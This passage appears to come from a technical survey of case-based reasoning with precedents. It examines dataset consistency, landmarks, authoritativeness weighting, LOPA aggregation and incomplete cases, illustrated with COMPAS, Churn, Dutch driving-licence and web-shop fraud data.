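The two measures can rank datasets differently. The Admission data have a lower share of consistent cases than the Churn sample but need fewer removals to become consistent. About 100 Admission cases conflict with at least one other case, but removing 16 of them ends every conflict, because a few exceptional cases each conflict with many others.

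Inconsistency is a useful sign that a prediction may be wrong. On the full Churn data, the best classifier's F1-score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.891 for consistent customers and 0.722 for inconsistent ones. Prakken and Ratsma suggest telling users when a focus case is inconsistent, but for Churn that warning would appear for about half of all customers.

They find the differences between the data sets unsurprising, since customers' preferences vary, admissions staff share some values, and biology governs mushrooms. But the data are a poor guide to real customers and staff. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) note that the Churn data describe a fictional company and that the creator of the Admission data entered some values at random.

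### Why larger data sets score lower

Adding a case can create a conflict but never removes one, because the old cases still force the same outcomes. A customer who is inconsistent in a sample of 500 will therefore also be inconsistent in the full data, but one who is consistent in the sample may become inconsistent when the remaining cases are added.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that every other customer contradicts a given customer with the same small probability q. The given customer is then consistent in a data set of n customers with probability

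> (1 − q)^(n − 1).

The sample's score of 84.2 per cent corresponds to a q of about 1 in 2,900. With the same q, only 9 per cent of the 7,032 customers would be consistent. The actual figure is 48.4 per cent, because some customers are far more exposed to conflicts than others. Still, the size of the data is enough to explain most of the fall from 84 to 48 per cent. A score of 48 per cent does not mean that half the labels are wrong.

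The share of cases that must be removed to make the data consistent is a steadier measure than the share of consistent cases. Liu and colleagues' theorem links consistency to classifiers that never switch away from an outcome because a case gained support for it, so the smallest number of removals equals the number of errors the best such classifier makes on the data. As the data grow, the share removed settles near a fixed error rate, whereas the share of consistent cases can keep falling. However, the share removed is too low in small samples, which are easier to fit, and for Churn it doubled between the sample and the full data.

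Adding features has the opposite effect to adding cases, because it makes fewer pairs of cases comparable. If k features were independent and no two cases tied on any of them, the probability that one of two cases was stronger on every feature would be 2^(1 − k). That is one half for two features, 1 in 64 for seven and about 1 in 524,000 for twenty. Real features are correlated and often tie, so more pairs are comparable than this, but a long list of features still hides conflicts. AF-CBA's justifications would be easier to read with fewer features, but Peters and colleagues note that selecting features makes the inconsistency worse.

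Consistency scores are therefore comparable only between data sets of similar size with similar features. Shuffling the outcomes at random and rerunning the test would be a better way to interpret a single score. If the real data score no better than the shuffled data, the score is no evidence that the outcomes followed a common standard.

### Landmark cases

Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case a *landmark* if the other cases do not force its outcome. They prove that the landmarks of a data set force exactly the same outcomes as the whole data set. Someone can therefore learn which outcomes a large body of precedents forces by reading only the landmarks. There may be very few of them, as in the mushroom data set, where 23 of the 8,124 cases are landmarks.

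They measured landmarks and consistency in several data sets, estimating the polarities in two ways. Prakken and Ratsma's method considers each feature's correlation with the outcome separately. Logistic regression estimates a weight for every feature at the same time.

| Data | Cases | Landmarks (correlation) | Consistent (correlation) | Landmarks (regression) | Consistent (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
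| Mushroom | 8,124 | 23 | 98.8% | 23 | 100% |
| Admission | 500 | 41 | 80.2% | 90 | 91.2% |
| Churn | 7,010 | 1,259 | 59.2% | 6,009 | 95.6% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% | 18 | 98.6% |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 634 | 71.1% | 462 | 48.5% |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% | 88 | 8.1% |

Van Woerkom and colleagues take the higher scores for the first three data sets as a sign that regression is the better method. This is convincing for the mushrooms, because the conflicts disappeared while the number of landmarks stayed the same, but much less so for Churn. With regression, 86 per cent of the Churn customers are landmarks, so few customers' outcomes follow from another's. Conflicts are rare largely because few customers are comparable. One possible cause is that long-standing customers also have high total costs. If regression gives these two features opposite polarities,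 a customer who is stronger on one will usually be weaker on the other. A high consistency score is therefore good evidence for a method only if the precedents also force many outcomes.

The scores also depend on how researchers prepare the data. With the same correlation method, Prakken and Ratsma found 48.4 per cent of Churn customers consistent, while van Woerkom and colleagues found 59.2 per cent. Van Woerkom and colleagues attribute the gap to the duplicate rows they removed. But their dataset has only 22 fewer customers, and removing 22 duplicates could not change the score by even half a percentage point, so the gap must have another cause.

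### Reoffending and judgements about reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial program used across the United States to assess offenders' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on people the program had assessed. Van Woerkom and colleagues described 5,873 of these people by age, sex, seriousness of the charge, days in jail, days in custody and number of earlier offences. The outcome was whether the person reoffended within two years. Only 8 per cent of the cases were consistent.

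Two people account for about three quarters of the inconsistent cases. One is a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. As a precedent, his case forces "will not reoffend" for almost everyone older with a shorter record, including 1,765 people who did reoffend. The other is a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend. Her case forces "will reoffend" for 2,296 people who did not.

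Both labels may be correct. As van Woerkom and colleagues explain, one person's behaviour does not constrain anyone else's, so there is no reason to expect reoffending to follow precedent. Judgements about the *risk* of reoffending should follow it, however, because an assessor who considers one person high-risk should say the same of someone younger with a longer record.

To illustrate this, they reduced the data to age and earlier offences, which lowered the score to 4.2 per cent, and then replaced the real outcomes with the verdicts of a simple rule. The rule predicts reoffending for everyone aged 18 to 20, for those aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The relabelled data were fully consistent and had six landmarks:

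| Age | Earlier offences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | will reoffend |
| 23 | 2 | will reoffend |
| 68 | 4 | will reoffend |
| 75 | 5 | will reoffend |
| 21 | 1 | will not reoffend |
| 24 | 3 | will not reoffend |

The two landmarks for "will not reoffend" are enough to reconstruct exactly when the rule gives that verdict. Decided cases can therefore contain a whole norm without anyone stating it, although here the norm was simple and applied consistently. The perfect score was guaranteed because youth or an earlier offence never lowers the risk under the rule, so the experiment does not show that human assessors would be consistent.

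#### COMPAS's own assessments

Van Woerkom et al., in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, tested the COMPAS program's assessments instead of the later behaviour of the people it assessed. Its risk scores looked highly inconsistent, which they attribute to important inputs missing from the published data. The levels of supervision it recommended were highly consistent. The analysis also found errors in how the data set converts raw scores to a ten-point scale, which shows that the test can find real faults in a data set. These errors seem to have gone unnoticed despite years of close study by researchers.

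#### Consistency and linear separability

Van Woerkom and colleagues also describe the consistency score as a measure of how *linearly separable* the data are. Data are linearly separable if a weighted sum of the features and a single cut-off can perfectly separate the two outcomes. Such data are consistent if the weights agree with the polarities, because a stronger case then has a sum at least as high.

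But data can be consistent without being linearly separable, as with the relabelled COMPAS dataset. The rule predicts reoffending for a 20-year-old with no earlier offences and for a 68-year-old with four, but not for a 24-year-old with three. For a weighted sum to match these predictions, being four years younger would have to count for more than three offences, and one more offence would have to count for more than being 44 years younger. No fixed weights meet both conditions. Consistency requires only that more support for an outcome never counts against it, so the importance of an offence can vary with age.

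### What causes an inconsistency

The conflict between loan applicants A and B could have at least six causes:

- *Mislabelling*: a clerk recorded the wrong decision for B.
- *A missing feature*: B had unpaid debts, which the data omit.
- *A wrong polarity*: the loan is meant for people starting their careers, so long employment counts against an applicant.
- *Interacting features*: long employment normally helps, but not in an industry that is about to collapse, where B works.
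- *A real exception*: the bank knowingly made a one-off concession to A.
- *An unjust decision*: the loan officer disliked B's accent.

The test gives the same result in all six situations because it compares only the recorded features and labels. Further checks can distinguish some of the causes.

A wrong polarity is the easiest cause of inconsistency to investigate, since one can change it and rerun the test. The conflicts in the mushroom data disappeared under the polarities from regression, so the labels probably didn't cause them. Correlation is especially unreliable for rare values. In the COMPAS data, 28 per cent of Asian people reoffended, compared with 40 per cent of white people, yet the correlation method ranked white people as the least likely to reoffend. Only 0.4 per cent of the people in the data were Asian, and such a small group can correlate only weakly with the outcome.

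Interacting features can also make data look inconsistent, as in the artificial welfare data, which concern a benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be nearby if the spouse is an in-patient and far away if the spouse is an out-patient, so distance has no fixed polarity. The two methods gave it opposite polarities based on tiny coefficients, 0.001 and −0.01, and their consistency scores differed by more than 20 percentage points. Every label was nevertheless correct, because a program had assigned them by applying the eligibility rules. When van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, type of patient and sex, and relabelled the cases to match, consistency rose to 100 per cent. Someone who suspects an interaction could also split the data, here into in-patients and out-patients, and estimate the polarities separately for each group.

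The test cannot reveal that the records lack a relevant feature, so finding a missing one requires information from outside the data. Canavotto's chapter in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) begins with a teacher who gives Ann more time for her homework because she is at a conference all week, but refuses Bob, who is at a conference for two days. These decisions conflict if the records say only "at a conference", but not if they include the length of the absence, because Ann then has the stronger case.

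Mislabelling, exceptions and injustice are the hardest to tell apart, because each appears as a row whose label does not fit the others. A row can conflict with hundreds of others and still be correct. The COMPAS data contain two people with that many conflicts whose labels may well be correct, and in a simplified version of the welfare data, a single correct refusal made every eligible applicant inconsistent. The rows with the most conflicts are the ones to check first, but someone who knows the case has to judge what happened.

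The test is also limited because it can detect arbitrary treatment, such as a refusal for B on a day when the loan officer was in a bad mood, but not an unjust policy that the bank applies uniformly. If the bank always prefers applicants from rich districts and the data include the district, a program that estimates polarities from the data will learn that a rich district favours a loan, and the decisions will be consistent. If the data omit the district, the same policy may show up as unexplained conflicts.

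### Deleting cases

The simplest response to an inconsistent data set is to delete cases until it is consistent. This restores clear answers, but Peters and colleagues object that it weakens the justifications and makes the method less transparent, since the user no longer sees all the data used to train the classifier. They would have had to delete 1,268 of the 6,000 cases in their sample of the COMPAS data.

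Deletion can also be arbitrary. Removing either A or B would end the conflict between them, but the two choices leave opposite precedents. When one case conflicts with many, deleting that case loses the least data, but it may be a justified exception that the system could have learned from.

### Weighting precedents by authoritativeness

Peters, Bex and Prakken proposed in a 2022 workshop paper, and developed in 2023, a way to keep all the cases but trust some more than others. They give each precedent a score for its *authoritativeness*, based on the cases for which it forces an outcome. Let a be the number of these cases, including the precedent itself, that received the outcome it forces, and d the number that received the opposite one. In a data set of N cases, they compare four formulas:

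- relative: a / (a + d)
- absolute: a / N
- product: the relative score multiplied by the absolute score
- harmonic: the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is high only if both are fairly high

The harmonic version can also give one score more weight than the other, but equal weights worked best. A precedent now fails to be a best precedent only if another precedent has fewer relevant differences from the focus case and is at least as authoritative.

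Peters and colleagues tested the formulas on six data sets. They counted *inconsistent forcings*, in which a best precedent forces the outcome opposite to the one a case received.

| Data | Without authoritativeness | Relative | Absolute | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 496 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Churn | 19,484 | 6 | 42 | 4 |
| US Supreme Court decisions | 62,600 | 52 | 262 | 16 |
| Missed medical appointments | 333,584 | 0 | 86 | 0 |
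| COMPAS | 492,176 | 0 | 256 | 0 |
| Online payment fraud | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The relative formula also made the choice of precedent more arbitrary. For COMPAS cases without a forcing precedent, the average number of best precedents rose from 37 to 307, compared with 42 for the harmonic formula. Peters and colleagues therefore recommend the harmonic formula.

These results are hard to reconcile with the published definitions. A precedent that forces an outcome has no relevant differences from the focus case, so no other precedent can have fewer, and the new criterion can never exclude it. The number of deletions needed for consistency doesn't depend on authoritativeness, yet the reported number for COMPAS falls from 1,268 to zero. The experiments must have used the scores in some further way, perhaps by ignoring a precedent when more authoritative ones oppose it, but the contradictory decisions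 would still be in the data.

The absolute score also has a problem. It is meant to favour precedents with broad support, but a precedent can have many agreeing cases simply because it forces an outcome for almost everybody. The 23-year-old man who did not reoffend forces that outcome for 2,271 people who also did not reoffend, and for 1,765 who did. His relative score is 0.56, his absolute score 0.39 and his harmonic score 0.46. A precedent with 50 agreeing cases and no opposing ones has a harmonic score of only 0.02. The recommended harmonic score thus gives one of the most disruptive cases in the data far more authority than a less widely supported one that no case opposes, a mistake the relative score avoids.

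#### Using earlier outputs

Peters and colleagues also tested the version of AF-CBA that cites a classifier's earlier outputs instead of its training labels. They trained a classifier on half the Churn data, applied it to the other half, and added each output to the case base as a precedent. They did this three times with different random splits. The resulting case bases had fewer inconsistent forcings than the same customers' original labels would have produced. Peters and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's tendency to mislabel exceptional customers in a way that makes them fit the pattern.

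The case base therefore becomes more consistent partly because the classifier makes mistakes. A classifier that refused every loan would have perfectly consistent outputs. Checking outputs for consistency can show whether a classifier treats similar people alike, but we have to compare them with the original labels to see whether it treats people as the human decision-makers did.

### Ranking decisions by court and date

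Courts also settle conflicts between decisions by considering who made each one and when. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds a hierarchy of courts and an order in time to classifier models of precedent. The model can then set aside decisions that a court has overruled or made *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of binding authority. The paper also identifies a condition under which hierarchy and time together always give an unambiguous answer.

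This approach relies on recognised reasons for preferring one decision to another, rather than on how many cases agree. Peters and colleagues likewise suggest that future work might rank a supreme court's decisions above those of lower courts. Most training data do not record who decided each case, but a bank could easily start recording which office or officer approved each loan.

### Forbidding new conflicts

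Canavotto's rule against adding new inconsistencies leaves the conflicting precedents in place, but her 2023 chapter explains how it still produces consistent obligations. If the precedents force only one outcome in a new case, that outcome is obligatory. If they force neither or both, the decider may choose either outcome, so precedents that conflict over a case impose no obligation in it.

This rule works well if conflicts are rare, as one would hope in a household. In data like the COMPAS set, where 92 per cent of the cases conflict with at least one other, it would leave the decider free to decide either way in almost every case. The rule also does not take into account how many decisions support each side, so one careless decision can cancel a hundred careful ones. Canavotto has so far developed it only for factors and leaves its extension to features with many values open.

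### An example on which the responses disagree

Suppose a household robot has records of ten evenings, with no reasons given:

| Evenings | Homework finished | Chores done | Close to bedtime | Two hours used | Sibling asleep | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | no | no | allow |

The parent allowed screen time on the one evening in the first row but refused it on three evenings when the case for it was stronger, so the decisions conflict. Tonight the homework is finished, the chores are not done, bedtime is close and the child has already had two hours, but no sibling is asleep. Tonight has one fewer factor against screen time than the evening in the first row, so that row forces "allow". It also has one more than the evenings when the parent refused, so the refusals force "refuse".

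Deleting as few cases as possible removes the first row, and the remaining records force "refuse". Canavotto's rule instead permits either decision. If the cases were ranked by date or by parent, the outcome would depend on when each evening was or which parent decided.

Different formulas for authoritativeness give different results. Peters and colleagues use authoritativeness to choose which precedent to cite for a given output, but one could also decide the case by following the most authoritative precedent that forces an outcome.

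| Precedent | Agree | Disagree | Relative | Absolute | Product | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single "allow" evening | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Any of the three refusals | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The relative formula favours "refuse", while the other three favour "allow" because of the six evenings in the last row, when the chores were done and bedtime was far off. Almost any parent would have allowed screen time on those evenings, so they are weak evidence about tonight.

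The right response depends on why the parent said yes on that one evening. If the parent pressed the wrong button, the robot should delete the record. If the two parents disagree about bedtime, they need to settle it between themselves, and until they do, the robot can reasonably treat both decisions as permissible. If it was a holiday, it is best to add "holiday" to the list of factors. The records then no longer conflict, and they force "refuse" tonight. The robot also keeps a precedent for the next holiday, which it would lose if it deleted the record.

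## Deciding new cases from precedents

AF-CBA starts from a classifier's output and builds an argument for it. A machine could instead decide new cases directly from the precedents, without a classifier. If the precedents force exactly one outcome in the focus case, the machine chooses that outcome. If they force neither outcome, or force both because they conflict, it can abstain, ask somebody, use a default, or estimate an answer by a looser method, such as similarity to earlier cases or numerical weights.

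### Fitness to drive in the Netherlands

People who apply for a Dutch driving licence report their health to the Central Office of Driving Certification. Clear rules often settle these applications, and medical experts decide the rest. Because of government policy, the office is reluctant to use machine learning, whose outputs are hard to explain. In *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, Nouwens, Borg and Prakken (2024) therefore tested whether past decisions could support the experts.

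They had 30,584 usable cases, described by dimensions such as eyesight. They estimated polarities from correlations, and an expert at the office corrected any that looked wrong. Free-text notes have no natural order, so the result model could handle only the 15,843 cases without them. Nouwens and colleagues used 80 per cent of all the cases as precedents and compared four methods on 7,630 of the others:

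- *Similarity*: copy the decision from the most similar precedent, ignoring polarities.
- *Default "fit"*: follow the precedents if they force exactly one outcome, and otherwise answer "fit".
- *Default "unfit"*: do the same, but otherwise answer "unfit".
- *Combined*: follow the precedents if they force exactly one outcome, and otherwise use similarity.

The similarity measure gives each dimension a difference between 0 and 1. For two positive numbers x and y, the difference is |x − y| / (x + y). Suppose the office once judged a driver with an eyesight score of 0.6 fit to drive. New applicants with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 both differ from that driver by 0.2, so they are equally close by this measure. The result model distinguishes them, because the precedent supports "fit" more strongly for the applicant who sees better.

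| Method | Accuracy | Unfit drivers passed | Fit drivers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 91.8% | 387 | 239 |
| Combined | 91.2% | 360 | 309 |
| Default "fit" | 69.6% | 2,186 | 132 |
| Default "unfit" | 63.9% | 52 | 2,702 |

The precedents forced a single outcome in only 2,926 cases, or 38 per cent, so the defaults decided most of the others. Choosing a default means judging whether it is worse to pass an unfit person or to refuse a fit one. Defaulting to "unfit" passed only 52 people whom the experts had judged unfit, but refused more than 2,700 whom they had judged fit.

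Similarity did slightly better even where the precedents forced an outcome. The published counts imply that the forced outcome matched the expert's decision in 2,742 of these 2,926 cases, or 93.7 per cent. The combined method differs from pure similarity only in these cases, and pure similarity got 43 more of them right, or 95.2 per cent. Nouwens and colleagues mainly blame inconsistency, since only 54.5 per cent of the cases without free text were consistent. A single eccentric decision about one applicant can force an outcome for many dissimilar applicants, whereas the similarity method uses it only for those who closely resemble that applicant.

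However, accuracy is a questionable standard here. In each of the 184 forced cases that count as errors, either the expert contradicted an earlier decision or a polarity was wrong. A method that reproduces such contradictory decisions scores higher, but it also reproduces the inconsistency. Nouwens and colleagues argue that matching human decisions is evidence of a good system only if the humans and the system use the same knowledge and reason with it in the same way, and if different humans decide alike. In their own data, the experts did not all decide alike. Staff at the office particularly valued alerts about inconsistent decisions, which similarity-based methods cannot provide without polarities. In their slides on the study, Nouwens and colleagues add that they did not compare the methods with human performance or test whether the methods are useful.

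The precedents contained a lot of information about the cases they left open. Of the 4,704 cases without a single forced outcome, 2,657 contained free text, and predictions based on similarity were right in 86.3 per cent of those. The totals imply that they were right in about 94 per cent of the other 2,047, where the precedents forced both outcomes or neither. A machine that always abstained in such cases would waste this information. But evidence of how experts tend to decide is weaker than a requirement to decide the same way again.

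### AF-CBA as a classifier

Compensation offers another way to go beyond forcing. Peters and colleagues (2026) tested whether AF-CBA could decide cases by itself. The method plays the game once for each outcome, without empty compensations, and the proponent may try each best precedent in turn. If the proponent can win for only one outcome, the method chooses that outcome. If the proponent can win for both or neither, it chooses the *majority class*, the more common outcome in the data.

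Peters and colleagues inferred the permitted compensations in two ways. The conditional version uses their earlier method, in which a preference between features applies only to cases that meet a rule's conditions. The simpler global version uses one set of SHAP scores for the whole data set. They compared both versions with a decision tree and a random forest, each with default settings. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of tests on its features, and a random forest combines the predictions of many trees.

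The data covered 500 university applicants (Admissions) and samples of 7,000 phone customers (Churn), terrorist incidents and people in the COMPAS data. For the incidents, the task was to predict whether each was a suicide attack. Since 94.8 per cent were not, a program that always answers "no" is 94.8 per cent accurate, and AF-CBA's accuracy of 95 per cent is hardly better. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more informative. It is 1 if the answers match the labels perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to them. The table gives the average MCC from cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used once as the test set. The figures in brackets are for a fifth of the data that Peters and colleagues held back.

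| Data | Decision tree | Random forest | AF-CBA, conditional | AF-CBA, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 0.28 (0.59) | 0.27 (0.55) | 0.46 (0.43) | 0.51 (0.46) |
| Churn | 0.31 (0.28) | 0.44 (0.41) | 0.36 (0.33) | 0.27 (0.24) |
| Terrorism | 0.80 (0.82) | 0.82 (0.81) | 0.38 (0.11) | 0.20 (0.18) |
| COMPAS | 0.18 (0.11) | 0.22 (0.14) | 0.15 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.04) |

The conditional version beat the decision tree on Churn but did far worse on the terrorism data. It also led on Admissions, but that lead is unreliable because it disappears on the held-back applicants. Only 39 of the 500 applicants had the rarer outcome, so the held-back group included about eight, and a few different predictions could change the ranking. No method did well on COMPAS.

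#### When only one outcome has a justification

These scores mix AF-CBA's own answers with the default. The next table shows how often the conditional version could justify one outcome, both or neither, and each method's MCC in the cases where it could justify only one.

| Data | One | Both | Neither | Decision tree | Random forest | AF-CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
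| Churn | 71% | 16% | 13% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Terrorism | 76% | 12% | 12% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| COMPAS | 14% | 86% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

On COMPAS, the default supplied 86 per cent of the answers, so the overall score is little evidence of how well AF-CBA itself performs. Where AF-CBA could justify only one outcome, it had the highest average score on every data set except the terrorism data. Peters and colleagues take this to suggest that it is right more often than the other models in such cases. The held-back data support this less clearly, since AF-CBA scored 0.52 on Admissions, against 0.64 for both comparison models, and tied with the random forest on Churn.

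The comparison also favours AF-CBA because AF-CBA selects the cases. It sets aside those in which it can justify both outcomes or neither, and the other models are tested on the rest. The remaining cases are partly just easier, since the random forest's score on COMPAS also rises, from 0.22 to 0.36. A random forest could also withhold its least certain answers, so a fairer test would let each model select the same number of cases to answer. The results do suggest that a user should trust AF-CBA more when it can justify only one outcome.

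The scores also do not measure what precedents can achieve alone. The SHAP scores behind the preferences come from another model, trained with gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Some of AF-CBA's success may therefore be due to that model. Peters and colleagues do not report how well that model classified the cases on its own. Running AF-CBA with randomly chosen preferences would help to show how much the precedents contribute.

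#### The size of the justifications

Peters and colleagues also measured whether people could plausibly read the justifications. On the held-back data, the conditional version's disputes averaged between 1.2 and 2.7 moves deep and never went deeper than three. They averaged 1 branch for Admissions, about 2 for Churn and the terrorism data, and 72 for COMPAS, where the largest dispute had 1,093 branches. The decision trees had between 38 and 1,993 end points.

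This comparison exaggerates AF-CBA's advantage because it compares the argument about one case with a tree that classifies every case. A decision tree can explain one answer with only the path that led to it, which had between 5 and 15 steps on average. AF-CBA's disputes were still shallower, but a single move can compare many features. The trees also grew without a size limit, so smaller ones might have performed as well. To understand AF-CBA's behaviour in general, a user would have to study the whole case base and all the preferences.

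AF-CBA could also be combined with another classifier. Peters and colleagues suggest using AF-CBA's answer when it can justify only one outcome, and otherwise using a more accurate but less interpretable model. The combined method for driving licences has the same structure, but falls back on similarity.

### Precedents that deserve different amounts of trust

When precedents conflict, a machine can abstain or try to work out which ones to trust. *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge* (Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, 2025) compares these options on 201 US court opinions about traffic stops. The courts had to decide whether the police had enough reason to suspect a drug offence to detain the driver. All the factors, such as nervous behaviour or refusing consent, favour a finding of suspicion. A precedent that found suspicion therefore forces the same finding in any new case that has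 at least the same factors, and a precedent that found no suspicion forces that result in any new case that has no additional factors.

The most cautious method gives an answer only if all the precedents that force an outcome agree. Another takes a majority vote among them. In *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, Morello and Ciabattoni proposed a vote that takes each precedent's reliability into account. Among the cases for which a precedent forces an outcome, its reliability is the share that received that outcome, which is the same as its relative authoritativeness. The method also uses the number of cases, because agreement in 75 cases out of 100 is stronger evidence than in three out of four.

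Many weak precedents can still outvote a strong one. The 2025 paper's new method, LOPA (Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator), reduces this risk by multiplying odds instead of adding votes. Suppose both outcomes are equally common, one precedent with a reliability of 0.9 supports "no suspicion", and three with a reliability of 0.6 each support "suspicion". A majority vote would choose "suspicion". Under LOPA, the first precedent gives odds of 9 to 1 for "no suspicion". The other three each give odds of 1.5 to 1 for "suspicion", which multiply to 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1. The combined odds are 9 / 3.4, or about 2.7 to 1 for "no suspicion", which is a probability of 73 per cent.

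Multiplying the odds assumes that the precedents are independent evidence. This is false when one precedent applies wherever another does, so LOPA discards the redundant ones. It cites an average of 2.5 precedents per decision, compared with 6.1 for the reliability-based vote.

Morello and colleagues tested the methods on 30 random splits of the data and scored them with macro-F1, a version of the F1-score that gives both outcomes equal weight. In the last column, every missing answer is replaced with "suspicion", the more common finding.

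| Method | Cases answered | Macro-F1, answered cases | Macro-F1, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only if precedents agree | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Majority vote | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Reliability-based vote | 85.9% | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| LOPA | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

The differences in the last column are too small to rank the methods, since each test set contained only about 40 cases. The other columns show that the cautious method gives the best answers but abstains on almost a third of the cases.

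LOPA reports a confidence for each answer, so users can choose how to balance answering more cases against answering them reliably. Macro-F1 generally rose as Morello and colleagues discarded the less confident answers. LOPA's confidence was low in some cases where all the precedents agreed but were unreliable, and high in some where they conflicted.

This confidence is an estimate of what a court will decide, not what it ought to decide. If courts often disregard a precedent, its reliability falls and LOPA gives it less influence. That is sensible for prediction, but a lower court may still have a duty to follow a precedent that other courts have ignored.

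### Asking only for facts that matter

A machine that neither abstains nor guesses has to ask people, which takes their time. Some cases are open only because facts are missing, and not every missing fact is worth finding out. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, show how to tell which missing facts could change the answer. A national police force has a simplified version of their system to help its analysts identify fraudulent web shops.

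The example has three precedents. A trustmark and a page of terms and conditions count in a shop's favour, and a fake payment option and complaints count against it.

| Precedent | Trustmark | Terms page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 10 | trustworthy |
| 2 | no | no | yes | 5 | untrustworthy |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | 2 | untrustworthy |

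A program can look up trustmarks and complaints, but it may overlook a terms page. An analyst has to start making a payment to find out whether the payment option is fake.

Suppose a new shop has a trustmark, a terms page and four complaints, but we don't know whether its payment option is fake. Even if it is, the shop is at least as trustworthy as the one in precedent 1, so the precedent forces the decision "trustworthy" and nobody needs to check the payment option. Odekerken and colleagues call a case *stable* when every way of filling in the missing facts leads to the same result.

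Another shop has no trustmark and six complaints, but it is not known whether it has a terms page or whether its payment option is genuine. If the payment option is fake, precedent 3 forces "untrustworthy". If it is genuine, the precedents force neither outcome. Both results hold with or without a terms page, so the payment option is *relevant* and the terms page is not. In general, a missing fact is relevant if changing it would change the result for at least one way of filling in the other missing facts.

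Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since six unknown dimensions with six values each already have 46,656. Checking the combinations most and least favourable to the shop is usually enough to test stability. If both give the same result, so does every combination in between. This shortcut works only if each dimension's possible values have a single best and a single worst. Otherwise there can be many extremes to check, and Odekerken and colleagues prove that no fast method can handle all such cases unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

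The screen-time robot could use the same test. On Wednesday the parent refused because the child had already had two hours, even though the homework was finished. On any later weekday when the two hours are used up and the chores are not done, that precedent forces "refuse", so the robot can answer without checking the homework, the time or whether the sibling is asleep.

#### Storing a decision before all the facts are known

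If a case is still open once the relevant facts are known, the analyst decides it and can add the decision to the case base. To keep the case base consistent, an analyst who wants to contradict a precedent must leave the new decision out, delete the precedent, or correct the recorded facts of one of the cases.

In the original system, an analyst could store a decision only after entering every fact, including ones that made no difference. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) removes this requirement. Suppose an analyst thinks that a working safe payment option is enough to make a shop trustworthy. The analyst can record that decision without knowing how many complaints there are, and the precedent then applies regardless of the number.

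Odekerken and colleagues note that this seems closely related to the reason model. In the household example, suppose the parent allows screen time because the homework is finished, although it is close to bedtime, and records "chores" as unknown. The decision then constrains later ones exactly as if the parent had cited the homework alone, because leaving a fact open has the same effect as leaving it out of the reason.

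The analyst may store such a decision only if the precedents do not force the opposite outcome under any way of filling in the missing facts. If they force one outcome under some ways of filling in those facts and the other outcome under others, the analyst has to investigate further. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (2024) combines both systems. The two 2023 papers prove that the methods work as described, but do not measure how much investigation the methods save the police.

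### Estimating weights of reasons

When nobody is available to ask, a machine can estimate how much each reason counts and add up the totals. Alcaraz and colleagues illustrate this with a piece of cake that you promised your mother to eat. Your hungry niece is watching, and earlier today she stole another child's toy. Suppose the reasons have these weights:

- for eating the cake: your promise (2) and your pleasure (2)
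- for giving it to your niece: her hunger (3) and her pleasure (2)
- against giving it to her: the theft, which you should not reward (3)

Eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 5 − 3 = 2, so you should eat it. Suppose your mother then releases you from the promise, which reduces its weight to zero, and you learn that your niece regrets the theft, which reduces the theft's weight from 3 to 1. Eating the cake now scores 2 and giving it away scores 5 − 1 = 4, so you should give it away. This model can therefore represent facts that change the weight of a reason without being reasons themselves, which the reason model's factors cannot do.

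A person has to specify the considerations and which ones affect which. The machine then estimates the weights with a *genetic algorithm*, a search method inspired by natural selection. It starts with ten candidate sets of weights and scores each by how many decided cases it gets right. It keeps some of the better sets, combines parts of others, and replaces individual weights at random. Alcaraz and colleagues repeated this for 100 rounds.

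Tests of the method used artificial cases generated from hidden weights, with 200 for training and 300 for testing. The method was right about 90 per cent of the time with 50 considerations, and well above 80 per cent with 100. Weighting every consideration equally gave the right answer in 62 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the formula for combining weights, so much of the accuracy came from the supplied structure rather than from learning.

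The method also tolerated errors in the training data. When Alcaraz and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a random one in up to 40 per cent of the training cases, accuracy still averaged above 90 per cent. This is encouraging for data in which people sometimes make careless mistakes. But random errors tend to cancel out because they shift the weights in different directions. Prejudice would not cancel out in this way, because it shifts the weights in the same direction every time. Alcaraz and colleagues have not tested the method on real decisions.

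#### What weights add to precedents

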